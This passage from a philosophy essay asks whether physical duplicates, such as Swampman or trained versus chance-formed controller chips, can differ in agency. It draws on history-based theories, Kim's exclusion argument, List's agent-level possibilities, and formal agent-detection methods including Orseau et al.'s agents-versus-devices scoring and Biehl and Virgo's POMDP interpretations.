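The reservation about single prompts applies less to newer training methods. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, describe methods that build multi-step decisions into the learning process. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys the same development. When a model's early steps affect what it sees later, and the reward depends on the outcome of the whole task, the training looks much more like the four-cell corridor example than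 like AlexNet's training.

In the comments on *Agents Tools and Simulators*, a LessWrong post, one of its authors draws a similar distinction between two chess programs. One learns to imitate grandmasters, so it will also make the mistakes a grandmaster would probably make. The other learns by reinforcement and tries to win from every position. The author thinks models trained only on text are like the imitator, while models with later reinforcement learning behave more like an agent that uses a simulator's output.

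Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, still deny that language model agents are "normal agents", because they inherit problems such as made-up answers and unpredictability from the models inside them. These objections concern what the systems do, so they apply equally to any physical duplicate. The chess comparison is also partly about behaviour, since the two programs would play different moves. Only Butlin's 2022 criterion could find a difference in agency between two language models with identical weights, if one had learned by reward and the other by imitation.

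### Does the past make any difference now?

The obvious objection to all these theories is that a system's present state screens off its past. Once we know a chip's microstate, its input and the laws, learning about its past doesn't improve our predictions:

P(steers right | microstate, input, laws, past) = P(steers right | microstate, input, laws)

The chance chip was never trained, but it does everything the trained chip does. So if being an agent depends on training, whether a system is an agent seems to make no difference to how it behaves.

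The past can be a cause even when the present state screens it off. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the ninth is enough to predict the fall of the tenth, but the push that toppled the first was still a cause. Likewise, training caused the trained chip's settings, which now cause its steering.

Dretske can add that his theory is meant to explain why a certain internal state leads to a certain movement, not why each movement occurs. The twins do differ in this respect. The trained chip's "lamp on" state leads to "steer right" because steering right used to bring a reward, while the same connection in the chance chip is a coincidence. So duplicates can behave alike for different reasons, and the explanation of why a chip has such useful settings is different for each.

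This reply works, but it limits what history can explain. The trained chip's past would explain how it became good at reaching the charging point, but not how it gets there on a particular run. Suppose someone moves the chip to a corridor where the lamp always indicates the wrong end. It will still steer to the right when the lamp is on, even though the correlation that gave its internal state content no longer holds. People who think agency should explain what a system is doing now will want a theory based on its present state.

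Butlin considers such a theory, on which actions come from reasoning in the moment. He objects that it can't separate AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But a theory could use other present differences between them. In the four-cell corridor, the chip's estimate for moving right from cell 2 is 9, exactly the discounted value of the reward it can reach from there. AlexNet contains nothing that matches its future inputs in this way. Butlin could reply that the number 9 is an estimate of future reward only because of how training produced it. Someone who rejects historical theories will say it is enough that the number matches the corridor and guides the chip's choices, as it also does in the chance duplicate.

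### What intuitions about Swampman are worth

Many people are sure that Swampman would have thoughts, and they reject any theory that denies it. In 1996 the journal *Mind & Language* published several papers on the case, including David Papineau's "Doubtful Intuitions". Lalor reports that Papineau and Millikan reply that they are proposing a theory of what thoughts are, as chemists did when they proposed that water is H₂O, rather than analysing the ordinary concept of a thought. On their view, an intuition about an impossible-sounding accident doesn't refute that kind of theory.

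Lalor agrees that intuition is unreliable here and suggests that we have learned to trust appearances because things that look, walk and quack like ducks are nearly always ducks. That is a good rule in a world where nothing duck-like forms by chance, but in Swampman's story a lookalike does form by chance. Our confidence also fades if we imagine Swampman appearing on a planet where the light is chaotic and nothing resembles anything on Earth, because it is much less clear what his thoughts would be about.

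Joseph Levine suggested in the same journal that Swampman might still have more general thoughts. Swampman might lack the concept of water but have the concept of a watery substance. Lalor replies that we can imagine watery substances only because we can refer to something real, such as water or liquids in general, and Swampman hasn't yet had contact with those.

The comparison with chemistry has a weakness. Chemists could test whether samples of water share a chemical structure, but all the thinkers and agents we know of have both a suitable history and a suitable present organisation, so the evidence fits a theory based on either. We would need a case like Swampman to tell the theories apart. If our intuitions about him are worthless, they can't refute a historical theory, but its defenders still need another reason to prefer history.

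Butlin accepts that Swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent, yet he relies on intuition when he says that AlexNet isn't one. These positions may be consistent, because AlexNet is a real system of a familiar kind, and judgements about familiar things are probably more reliable.

### How soon a duplicate would acquire a history

Even if agency requires a history, Swampman may become an agent soon after he appears. In Lalor's example, he appears just as a fly is bothering the man he duplicates, and both start to wave a hand. If there is also a fly near Swampman, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor argues that Swampman's states are now about the fly, because feedback from the fly sustains them. On this view, he could begin to see the edges of a tree after moving his eyes a few times, and he would acquire other thoughts one by one as he came into contact with the things they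 are about.

Karen Neander and Millikan are much stricter. They think learning has to start from basic perceptual abilities, and that these can't represent anything without an evolutionary history. Swampman has no such history, so he can only "replica-learn", as Neander puts it, however long he lives. Lalor finds this dogmatic, because it treats evolution as the only process that could get learning started.

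The frozen chance chip will never acquire a history of learning on any of these views, because neither success nor failure can change its settings. But if a factory made thousands of copies because the chip steered well, the copies would exist because of what the original did. They could then have a function, as Lalor says the children of Swampman-like creatures would. Butlin would probably deny that this gives them a goal.

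A chance duplicate of the four-cell chip that could still learn is more puzzling. Its estimates are already correct, so when it moves right from cell 2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and the estimates don't change. The same is true of every later move. If a duplicate becomes an agent only when learning helps to explain its outputs, this one may never become an agent, while one with slightly wrong estimates would soon start to correct them and become an agent. It is hard to believe that having correct estimates from the start could keep a system from being an agent.

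Lalor's view avoids this, because he thinks reinforcement doesn't require trial and error. Someone who rides a bicycle perfectly on the first attempt is really riding it. Similarly, the duplicate's first success could count as feedback that keeps its settings in place, since the duplicate would have changed them if they had been wrong. But that is a fact about what the duplicate would do under other conditions, and it was already true before the first run. If this fact is what matters, there seems to be little reason to require the duplicate to have a history.

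### Agency and moral responsibility

Philosophers also argue about whether history matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate question from whether it matters for agency. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* starts from artificial agents that learn by reinforcement and asks whether it could be appropriate to praise, blame or punish them. That question would make no sense if being an agent were enough for being responsible.

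Alfred Mele's best-known example involves two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is equally talented but more relaxed, until her dean secretly has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Afterwards she works as hard as Ann. Mele argues that Ann acts autonomously but Beth doesn't. Harry Frankfurt and others have held that people's responsibility for acting on their values doesn't depend on how they acquired them. Michael McKenna defended that position against Mele's arguments before proposing "a modest historical theory" in 2016. David Zimmerman's 2003 paper on the dispute contrasts "personal history" with "psychological structure".

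All sides can agree that Beth is an agent. She plans her lectures and writes her papers on purpose, even if she doesn't deserve the credit for working so hard. If history matters here, it affects how we should judge her for her actions rather than whether she performs them.

The kinds of history required in the two debates can also differ. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think that responsible people must have made the mechanism behind their actions their own over time, which Swampman hasn't done. Mele's requirement is mainly negative, in that a person's values must not come from the kind of manipulation Beth suffered. Swampman has no past, so nobody has manipulated him, and he could meet Mele's requirement while failing Dretske's and Butlin's. But he could be responsible for something only if he could act.

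## Whether physics fixes agency at all, and what agency then causes

So far, every difference between the twins has been a physical difference in their surroundings or pasts. But perhaps two whole worlds could be physically identical and still differ in agency. If they can't, physics fixes which things are agents, but physical causes then seem to produce every effect, which leaves agency with nothing to cause.

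### Facts about who I am

List argues that some facts escape physics because they hold only from someone's point of view. His argument has three premises:

1. Some facts about subjective experience are first-personal and indexical. (An indexical fact depends on who, where or when you are, such as the fact that it is raining here.)
2. Physical facts, as we usually understand them, are third-personal and non-indexical.
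3. First-personal and indexical facts could be different even if every third-personal and non-indexical fact were the same.

It follows that some facts about experience do not supervene on physical facts.

An example from David Lewis supports the third premise. Two gods live on different mountains, and each knows every non-indexical fact about the world, including what both gods are like, but neither knows which god he is. List represents this with centred worlds, each pairing a world with a point of view inside it. The two gods' centred worlds share every physical fact and differ only in which god is "I".

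Critics can object to the first premise that "I see a tomato", when List says it, states the same fact as "Christian List sees a tomato". List replies, following Thomas Nagel, that we could describe the whole world, including Nagel and all his thoughts, and still leave out the fact that Nagel expresses by saying "I am Nagel". The second premise has exceptions. On Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, some physical facts hold only relative to an observer, though List doesn't consider this the conventional picture of physics.

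Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that duplicate worlds can differ in agency. Switching from one god's point of view to the other's changes which of them is "I", but the world still contains the same agents with the same abilities.

We would need two more premises to reach a conclusion about agency. The first is that nothing can be an agent without experience. The second is that a physical duplicate of our world could lack experience, so that its people were what David Chalmers calls zombies. Daniel Dennett denied that we can really conceive of zombies, and conceiving of something doesn't make it possible anyway. We can conceive that Goldbach's conjecture, an unproven claim about prime numbers, is false, even though it may be a necessary truth. The first premise is also doubtful, because a zombie would still buy a ticket, find the right platform and get to work. It would steer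 outcomes towards goals, which is all the working definition of agency requires.

### Agents as causes in their own right

Agent-causal theories more directly threaten the idea that physics fixes agency. On the standard theory, a woman's wanting a drink causes her to reach for a glass. Agent-causal theorists, starting with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, say that the woman herself causes the reaching, and that we can't reduce this to events inside her. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) quotes Timothy O'Connor's description of an "ontologically primitive causal power" that nevertheless depends causally on a person's microphysical structure.

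If a law of nature ties this power to a certain structure, physical duplicates in our world will both have the power or both lack it. But that law would be an addition to the laws of physics. Another world could have all our physics without the additional law, and it would contain perfect physical copies of us who were not agents.

If physics involves chance, the two worlds could even match physically throughout their histories. In one world, a woman raises her arm by using her agent-causal power. In the other, the same particles move in the same way by chance, and she causes nothing. Global supervenience would fail, because only one of two physically identical worlds would contain an agent. This is a serious drawback for the theory, since we could never tell by observation which of these worlds we live in. Agent-causal theorists can avoid it by saying that the structure guarantees the power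 with metaphysical necessity, but they then have to explain why the power isn't just something physical.

### Whether agency needs an open future

Helen Steward holds that agency is incompatible with determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws, leaves only one possible future. In her view, to act is to settle something that was not settled before. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) gives the example of choosing coffee over tea at breakfast. If the Big Bang already guaranteed that he would have coffee, he had nothing left to settle.

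On Steward's view, agency requires indeterminism. If two people had the same microstate but one lived under deterministic laws and the other under indeterministic laws, only the second could be an agent. They wouldn't be physical duplicates as defined here, because duplicates share their laws. Steward's requirement therefore gives us no reason to treat the twin controllers differently. If their circuits are deterministic, neither chip settles anything when the lamp comes on.

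Karin Boxer replies that we can understand agency without requiring anyone to close off open possibilities. List thinks this weakens the concept of agency, though he also points out that physical indeterminism might not help. If a random event in someone's brain determines whether they choose coffee or tea, that looks like luck rather than control. We also don't know whether the laws of physics are deterministic, because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations.

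### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose physics does fix agency. When the woman orders coffee, her intention supervenes on the state of her brain, and that brain state seems to be enough to move her lips. Jaegwon Kim asked of any such higher-level state M and its physical base P, "why cannot P displace M as a cause of any putative effect of M?" We can set out his exclusion argument as follows:

1. The intention M is not identical to the brain state P that realises it.
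2. M supervenes on the physical, so P guarantees that M is present.
3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Here P, or something else physical, is sufficient for the movement of her lips.
4. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless the effect has two independent causes, like a death from two simultaneous gunshots.
5. M and P are not independent in this way.
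6. Therefore M does not cause her lips to move.

Premise 3 is called the causal closure of the physical. Kim avoided the conclusion by rejecting premise 1, at least for mental states like intentions. If M is identical to P, there is only one cause, and the intention causes whatever the brain state causes. The argument is therefore a problem for people who accept supervenience but deny that M is identical to P, often because of multiple realisability.

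### Making a difference

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List summarises a reply that he and Peter Menzies published in 2009. They understand a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if the cause were absent.

Potter and Mitchell describe neurons that fire only when enough signals reach them within a short time. Suppose a neuron has five inputs and fires when at least three of them are active. Of the 32 possible patterns of input, 16 make it fire. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 are now active, and the neuron fires. We can compare two candidates for the cause:

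| Candidate cause | If it were absent, would the neuron still fire? | Does it make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly inputs 1, 2 and 3 are active | Possibly, for example if input 4 were active as well | No |
| At least three inputs are active | No | Yes |

The exact pattern is sufficient for the firing, but the higher-level state makes the difference. Similarly, a taxi driver who intends to go to Victoria Station would still go there if a few of his neurons fired slightly differently, but not if he lacked the intention. If difference-making is what matters for causation, premise 4 of Kim's argument is false, because a higher-level state can make the difference even when there is a sufficient physical cause.

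List uses the same idea to respond to Benjamin Libet's experiments, which found preparatory activity in people's brains before they were aware of intending to move. Since people can still abort the movement after this activity begins, List argues that the activity doesn't make the difference to whether they move.

The reply depends on what List and Menzies call realisation-insensitivity, which means that the effect stays the same when a different physical state realises the same higher-level state. If the neuron responded to exactly which inputs were active, the exact pattern of inputs would make the difference, rather than the higher-level state. We therefore have to settle case by case whether agency causes anything.

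Kim could also answer that he was asking what *produces* the movement, not what it varies with. Nobody can switch on "at least three inputs" without switching on particular inputs, and those inputs supply the current that makes the neuron fire. So the reply succeeds if a cause is what the effect varies with, which is a reasonable understanding of causation but one Kim can reject.

A reductionist can accept the example and say that "at least three inputs" is a physical state, because it is the 16 patterns joined by "or". List answers that an intention may have infinitely many possible realisers. An infinite system has uncountably many sets of states, while a language has only countably many expressions, so most of those sets have no description in the language of physics. But ordinary language and psychology also have only countably many expressions, and the properties expressed in them could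 all be among those that have a physical description. Counting alone therefore doesn't show that intentions are not physical.

### Options at the level of agents

List also uses higher-level states to answer Steward. He argues that "possible" means different things in different sciences, and that the possibilities relevant to agency are those in our best theories of human behaviour. These theories describe people as choosing between options. They leave out most physical detail, so many microstates count as the same agent-level state.

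Suppose a woman is standing at a café counter and hasn't yet decided what to order. Four microstates could realise this agent-level state, and the laws are deterministic:

| Microstate now | Agent-level state now | Microstate a minute later | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Undecided | n₁ | Orders coffee |
| m₂ | Undecided | n₂ | Orders coffee |
| m₃ | Undecided | n₃ | Orders coffee |
| m₄ | Undecided | n₄ | Orders tea |

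Each microstate has only one possible future, but the agent-level state "undecided" has two, coffee and tea. Supervenience still holds, because each microstate realises only one agent-level state. Three of the four microstates lead to coffee, but this doesn't make the probability of coffee 75%, because the microstates may not be equally likely. If m₄ had also led to coffee, ordering tea would not have been an option at the agent level.

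Critics object that this openness only reflects our ignorance of the woman's microstate. If she is in m₁, she is going to order coffee. List replies that indeterminism at the agent level is not a claim about microstates. He adds that there may be no most fundamental level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism, in which case no level would settle whether the world is deterministic.

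This shows that the two descriptions are consistent, but Steward also thinks an agent must settle something that was unsettled, and m₁ had already settled the order before the woman decided. List has to say that the order was settled physically but not agentially. That answer meets Steward's requirement only if the requirement concerns the world as psychology describes it, rather than the whole world.

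Branching is also easy to find. If we describe a tossed coin only as "in the air", it can land heads or tails, yet the coin has no options. List answers that free agency requires more than branching. The agent must intentionally endorse what she does, another choice must have been possible, and her intention must make the difference to what she chooses. This is a good answer, but it means branching can't be what makes something an agent.

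The twins have no options in the state "in the middle, lamp on", because every microstate that realises it leads to the right. If we leave the lamp out of the description, the state "in the middle" has two possible futures, but only because we have ignored what the chips respond to. Either way, the twins have the same options, because two systems in the same microstate are also in the same agent-level state, as long as being in that state doesn't depend on their pasts or surroundings.

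### Eight criteria for agent causation

Potter and Mitchell try to combine several of these ideas into an account of agent causation that needs nothing supernatural. They give eight criteria and call each one necessary, but a matter of degree. The last column considers a duplicate that has just formed by chance, in matching surroundings:

| Criterion | What it requires | Could the duplicate differ from the original? |
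|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and a system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | No |
| Persistence | The system lasts over time | Yes, in how long it has lasted |
| Endogenous activity | The system starts some of its activity itself | No |
| Holistic integration | The parts depend on each other too much for any one part to be the cause | No |
| Low-level indeterminacy | The lowest-level state and laws don't determine the next state | No |
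| Multiple realisability | Higher-level patterns matter more than their exact physical details | No |
| Historicity | Evolution or learning has given the system's internal patterns a meaning | Yes |
| Agent-level normativity | Things are good or bad for the system as a whole | Yes, if this comes from its history |

Because historicity is on the list, physical duplicates can differ in agency on this account. Potter and Mitchell say that patterns in the brain have causal power solely because of what they mean to the organism, and that this meaning comes from the past. But a chance duplicate's patterns would move its muscles in the same way, so, as with Dretske's theory, the past can explain only why the patterns are there.

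Potter and Mitchell argue that chance at the lowest level leaves room for higher-level patterns to influence what happens. This puts them closer to Steward than to List, who thinks that physical determinism is irrelevant to agency. Their argument from chance doesn't answer Kim, who could change premise 3 to say that physical causes fix the *odds* of every physical effect, and then ask what is left for an intention to cause. Their use of multiple realisability answers him better. It works much like List and Menzies's reply, which doesn't need indeterminism.

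### A sequence that is supposed to escape supervenience

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) accept that a higher-level state can't cause anything new if its physical base always determines it. They therefore look for something in the agent that doesn't supervene on the base. They propose an index sequence, a list of which of the system's functions to combine and in what order.

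For a simple version, suppose the base is one adjustable number, a. Function F adds a to its input, and function G doubles its input. A pair of index sequences specifies an equation, and feedback adjusts a until the equation holds. With an input of 3, changing the sequences has this effect:

| What the sequences require | The two sides | Value that a moves to |
|---|---|---|
| G then F gives the same as F then G | 6 + a and 6 + 2a | 0 |
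| F twice gives the same as G | 3 + 2a and 6 | 1.5 |

The sequences change according to their own law, so the system obeys two laws. Leaving out some of the inputs, they are:

x_{t+1} = p(x_t, error set by c_t)

c_{T+1} = P(c_T, w_T)

Here x is the base, c is the pair of sequences, and w is other quantities outside the base. Ohmura and colleagues say the second law plays the role of "I" and starts the agent's actions. They also say that the system is physically implementable and does not violate the causal closure of the physical.

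These claims are consistent only because the "base" is just part of the physical system. Ohmura and colleagues count certain physical quantities as the base and place everything else, including the sequences, outside it. Although c can change while x stays the same, a real machine has to store c somewhere, perhaps as charges in memory cells, and those charges are part of its microstate. Two machines with the same microstate would therefore store the same sequences. Ohmura and colleagues compare the sequences to DNA codes, which also can't change without a change in the DNA's molecules.

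If we add the memory cells to the base, the two laws become one law for the whole machine. The sequences then count as an epiphenomenon, something with no causal power, by Ohmura and colleagues' definition. The memory cells clearly affect what the machine does, so this seems too harsh, but they do so in the ordinary way that one part of a machine affects another, as when a timer changes a thermostat's setting. If the sequences were not stored in anything physical, they could escape supervenience, but the machine would then need something that physics doesn't describe.

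The model may still be a useful account of how a system changes its own goals, but it gives no reason to think that physical duplicates could differ in agency. A perfect copy of the machine would have the same sequences and follow the same two laws.

### Where the agent went

Reduction can also seem to leave the agent out. Wallace, in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, points out that the standard theory has to treat the agent's causal role as nothing more than what her mental states contribute. If the woman's desire and belief make her order coffee, she seems to be only the place where this happens. Philosophers call this worry the problem of the disappearing agent.

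Reductionists usually answer by finding something in the mind that plays the agent's role. J. David Velleman says a person is an agent because she contains a system that performs the functions we ordinarily credit to her, such as initiating actions. Frankfurt suggested that an action is a person's own when it comes from a desire she wants to act on. On this view, when an addict who hates his craving takes the drug, the action is less his own than it would be if he were happy to be an addict.

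Wallace thinks these answers explain how mental events add up to an exercise of agency, but not how the agent herself comes to be the one exercising it. The woman isn't identical to her desire for coffee, since she will still exist when the desire has gone. Agent-causal theorists fill this gap by treating the agent as a basic cause. Wallace prefers to keep the reduction and extend it to the agent, so that both the agent and her agency depend on more basic things.

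Potter and Mitchell make the complaint themselves, arguing that only an agent can have beliefs and intentions. But they then say that agent causation is just all of an agent's psychological states, integrated and given meaning by history. A reductionist could accept almost all of that. When we learn how an engine's pistons turn its crankshaft, we don't conclude that the engine does nothing. Likewise, the woman can order the coffee by having desires and beliefs that cause her to order it.

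If the reductionist is right, copying everything that makes up the woman also copies the agent. Someone who thinks that reduction leaves the agent out has to say what such a copy would lack. One answer is the woman's past, which the copy might lack, but that past is physical too. Another is an agent-causal power that nothing physical guarantees, which even a physical copy of the whole world might lack.

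## Scoring a system as an agent or as a mechanism

Daniel Dennett asks how well we can predict a system by treating it as an agent, rather than looking for an ingredient in agents that a physical copy might lack. In what he calls the intentional stance, we assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that it will work as its designer intended. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay, gives the example of computer users, who rarely think about the hardware unless something has gone wrong.

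Dennett claims that if we can reliably predict a wide range of a system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, the system really does have beliefs, because the patterns that make such predictions work are real. But someone who knew enough physics could predict a chess program's moves from its circuits alone, so successful prediction doesn't tell us which stance to take, and we need some way of comparing them.

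### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. A Go-playing program is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is simply to win, while its rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn the heating on below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

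The calculation starts with a list of possible devices d and a list of possible goals u, each with a weight w. The weights in each list add up to one. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs, the two lists give these probabilities to what the system did:

M_device(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here π_u is the policy of an agent with goal u. If we initially think that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives:

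P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The twin controllers have four possible error-free rules from the lamp to the steering, so we can give each a weight of 1/4. Suppose the only possible goals are to reach the charging point and to reach the empty end, with a weight of 1/2 each. After we see a chip steer right with the lamp on and left with it off, only one rule and one goal fit. M_device is then 1/4 and M_agent is 1/2, so the probability that the chip is an agent is 2/3. If we add two goals, to always reach the right-hand end and to always reach the left-hand end, each goal's weight falls to 1/4 and the probability falls to 1/2.

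### Balloons in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter can choose the triangle's moves, so the score measures how the path looks, regardless of what produced it.

A device in this world responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations. The device model learns from the triangle's earlier moves what it tends to do in each situation. It gives the first move in a new situation a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move the next two times it is in that situation, the model gives those moves probabilities of 2/5 and 1/2. The agent model assumes that the triangle knows the map and wants one of the balloons, but sometimes makes a wrong move. It averages over all possible error rates, so it also covers agents that often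 make mistakes.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so the lower score is the better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
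| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

The difference of 6.85 for the straight path to the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The detour to the blue balloon still indicates an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there.

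The result for the random path means very little. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either model. The method classifies the triangle as a device only because it compares just two explanations, and both are bad.

The path with a change of goal shows that the verdict can depend on which agents are considered. Its agent score was 30.30 only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals. Without such agents the score was 92.14, and the path would have counted as a device's by a wide margin. Similarly, avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they considered, so the wall-follower's high agent score shows only that it wasn't heading for a balloon. Adding wall avoidance as a goal might not have changed the verdict, though, because wanting to avoid walls doesn't determine which way to turn.

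### Counting bits

To avoid choosing the lists by hand, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every rule a computer could follow. Each rule gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its shortest description in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. They propose doing the same for goals.

Suppose that the shortest device description of some system takes 40 bits, the shortest agent description takes 25, and both predict the system's behaviour perfectly. If we ignore longer descriptions, whose weights are much smaller, the odds are:

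M_agent / M_device = 2^−25 / 2^−40 = 2^15 = 32,768 to 1 in favour of an agent

But the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. The standard response is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest description of x in language A. The proof is short. Anyone can run a B program in A by putting an interpreter for B in front of it, so switching to A never adds more than the length of the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x.

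For a description millions of bits long, a few hundred bits hardly matter. But the comparison between agents and devices depends on the *difference* between two lengths. Each can change by up to c, so the difference can change by up to 2c. Suppose a second language has ready-made commands for reacting to walls and colours but none for planning a route. This could make the device description 12 bits shorter and the agent description 8 bits longer:

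| Language | Device description | Agent description | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 bits | 25 bits | 32,768 to 1 for agent |
| Second | 28 bits | 33 bits | 32 to 1 for device |

The comparison has moved by 20 bits and the verdict has reversed, although the system and its behaviour are unchanged. The theorem allows this whenever c is at least 12. Interpreters for real programming languages are usually far longer than 12 bits, so the theorem also allows much larger reversals.

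Orseau and colleagues also apply the theorem to agents and devices. A device's rule can be any program, including one that takes a goal and works out the best action. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more bits than describing its goal and adding a program of this kind. In the first language above, the 40-bit device might be the 25-bit goal preceded by a 15-bit planning program. The "agent" and the "device" would then be the same program, and the odds of 32,768 to 1 would arise only because the method leaves the 15 bits of planning out of the agent's description.

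One alternative is to assign lower probability to slow programs as well as long ones. Planning is slow, so this makes it harder to describe an agent as a device. Orseau and colleagues point out that everything might then look like an agent, since agents are still not penalised for the time they spend planning. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. The 25-bit goal in the example would then count as 50 bits, and the odds would become 1,024 to 1 in favour of a device.

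None of this refutes Orseau and colleagues, who call their definition relative and accept that the observer's biases and background knowledge affect the result. But the calculation measures how convenient it is for a particular observer to describe something as an agent. If agency is supposed to be a fact about the system, we need a reason to prefer one language over others.

### When more data would help

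More data can outweigh the effect of the choice of language if the two descriptions make different predictions. Suppose the agent description gives each move the system makes a probability of 0.9, while the device description gives it 0.5. Each move shifts the comparison by log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, towards the agent description. After 24 moves, the total shift outweighs a 20-bit change caused by switching languages.

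If the two descriptions always make the same predictions, more data never changes their relative weights. With the original two goals, the probability that a chip in the corridor is an agent stays at 2/3 even after a million runs. Orseau and colleagues write that the bias in Solomonoff's method vanishes quickly as evidence comes in. That is true of the method's predictions, which soon become almost as good as those of the best description available, but the bias remains in the relative weights of descriptions that make the same predictions.

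We might be able to separate them by changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do. The twins keep following the same rule after we rewire their carts, which seems to show that they are only devices. But someone could reply that each chip still wants to reach the charging point and doesn't know that we rewired the cart. Unless something limits which beliefs we can attribute to a system, we can explain almost anything it does by choosing suitable beliefs and goals.

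### Consistent beliefs

Biehl and Virgo limit them by looking inside the system. They assume we already know how it works and check whether treating it as an agent is consistent, not whether doing so gives better predictions.

Their test uses a kind of problem called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In such a problem, someone has to act without seeing everything that matters. It consists of:

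- a set of hidden states h, such as where the charging point is
- a set of actions a
- a set of sensor values s
- a rule κ(h′, s | h, a), which gives the probability of the next hidden state and sensor value
- a reward r(h, a) for each action in each hidden state

The aim is to maximise the total expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Since the hidden state is unknown, a solver keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each hidden state. After taking action a and receiving sensor value s, the solver updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

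b′(h′) = Σ_h κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h) / Σ_{h,k} κ(k, s | h, a) b(h)

The denominator sums the probabilities of all the ways s could have occurred, with k standing for each possible next state. The best policy, π*, then gives the best action for each belief.

The system itself is a machine with internal states m. Its state determines its output ω(m), and each input moves it to a new state. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns a belief to every internal state. It has to meet two conditions:

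1. When an input moves the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) must be the belief that Bayes' rule gives when we start from ψ(m).
2. The machine's output must be the best action for its belief, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo give an example of such a machine, based on a POMDP that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the current hidden state is state 1. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine is certain of hidden state 2. It takes action 1, after which the two hidden states are equally likely. It then receives sensor value 1, which has a probability of 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. Bayes' rule gives (1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25. The machine's number does move to 0.25, and this interpretation would have failed if it had moved to 0.4 instead.

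### One system, many interpretations

These conditions rule out many interpretations, but they still leave a lot. Suppose each twin has one internal state for "the lamp is on" and another for "the lamp is off". All of the following interpretations pass the test:

| What the chip believes when the lamp is on | What it wants |
|---|---|
| The charging point is on the right | To reach the charging point |
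| The charging point is on the left | To avoid the charging point |
| The lamp is on | To steer right when the lamp is on and left when it is off |

The middle row works because the test requires a belief only to change in the right way, not to be true. The output depends on beliefs and goals together, so we can change one and make up for it by changing the other.

The interpretation in the bottom row is trivial, and we can construct one like it for any machine whose inputs and internal state completely determine what it does next. We let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state, and reward the machine for doing whatever it does in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine has correct beliefs and always acts optimally.

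A machine can have several interpretations even when we consider only its beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, describe a machine that keeps a separate count of two kinds of input, such as heads and tails. We can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. After seven heads and three tails, and assuming it started with no preference between biases, it would give the next toss a 67% chance of landing heads. We can also interpret it as deciding between two particular coins, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time and one that lands heads a third of the time. It would then give the next toss a 65% chance of landing heads. Both interpretations fit the machine because it stores only the two counts.

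Virgo and colleagues also note that every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which its model of the world leaves nothing to learn. A machine with a finite number of states can have a more interesting interpretation only if some inputs can never cause certain changes of state. If any input could move the machine from any state to any other, it couldn't be keeping track of anything.

### Goals for every behaviour

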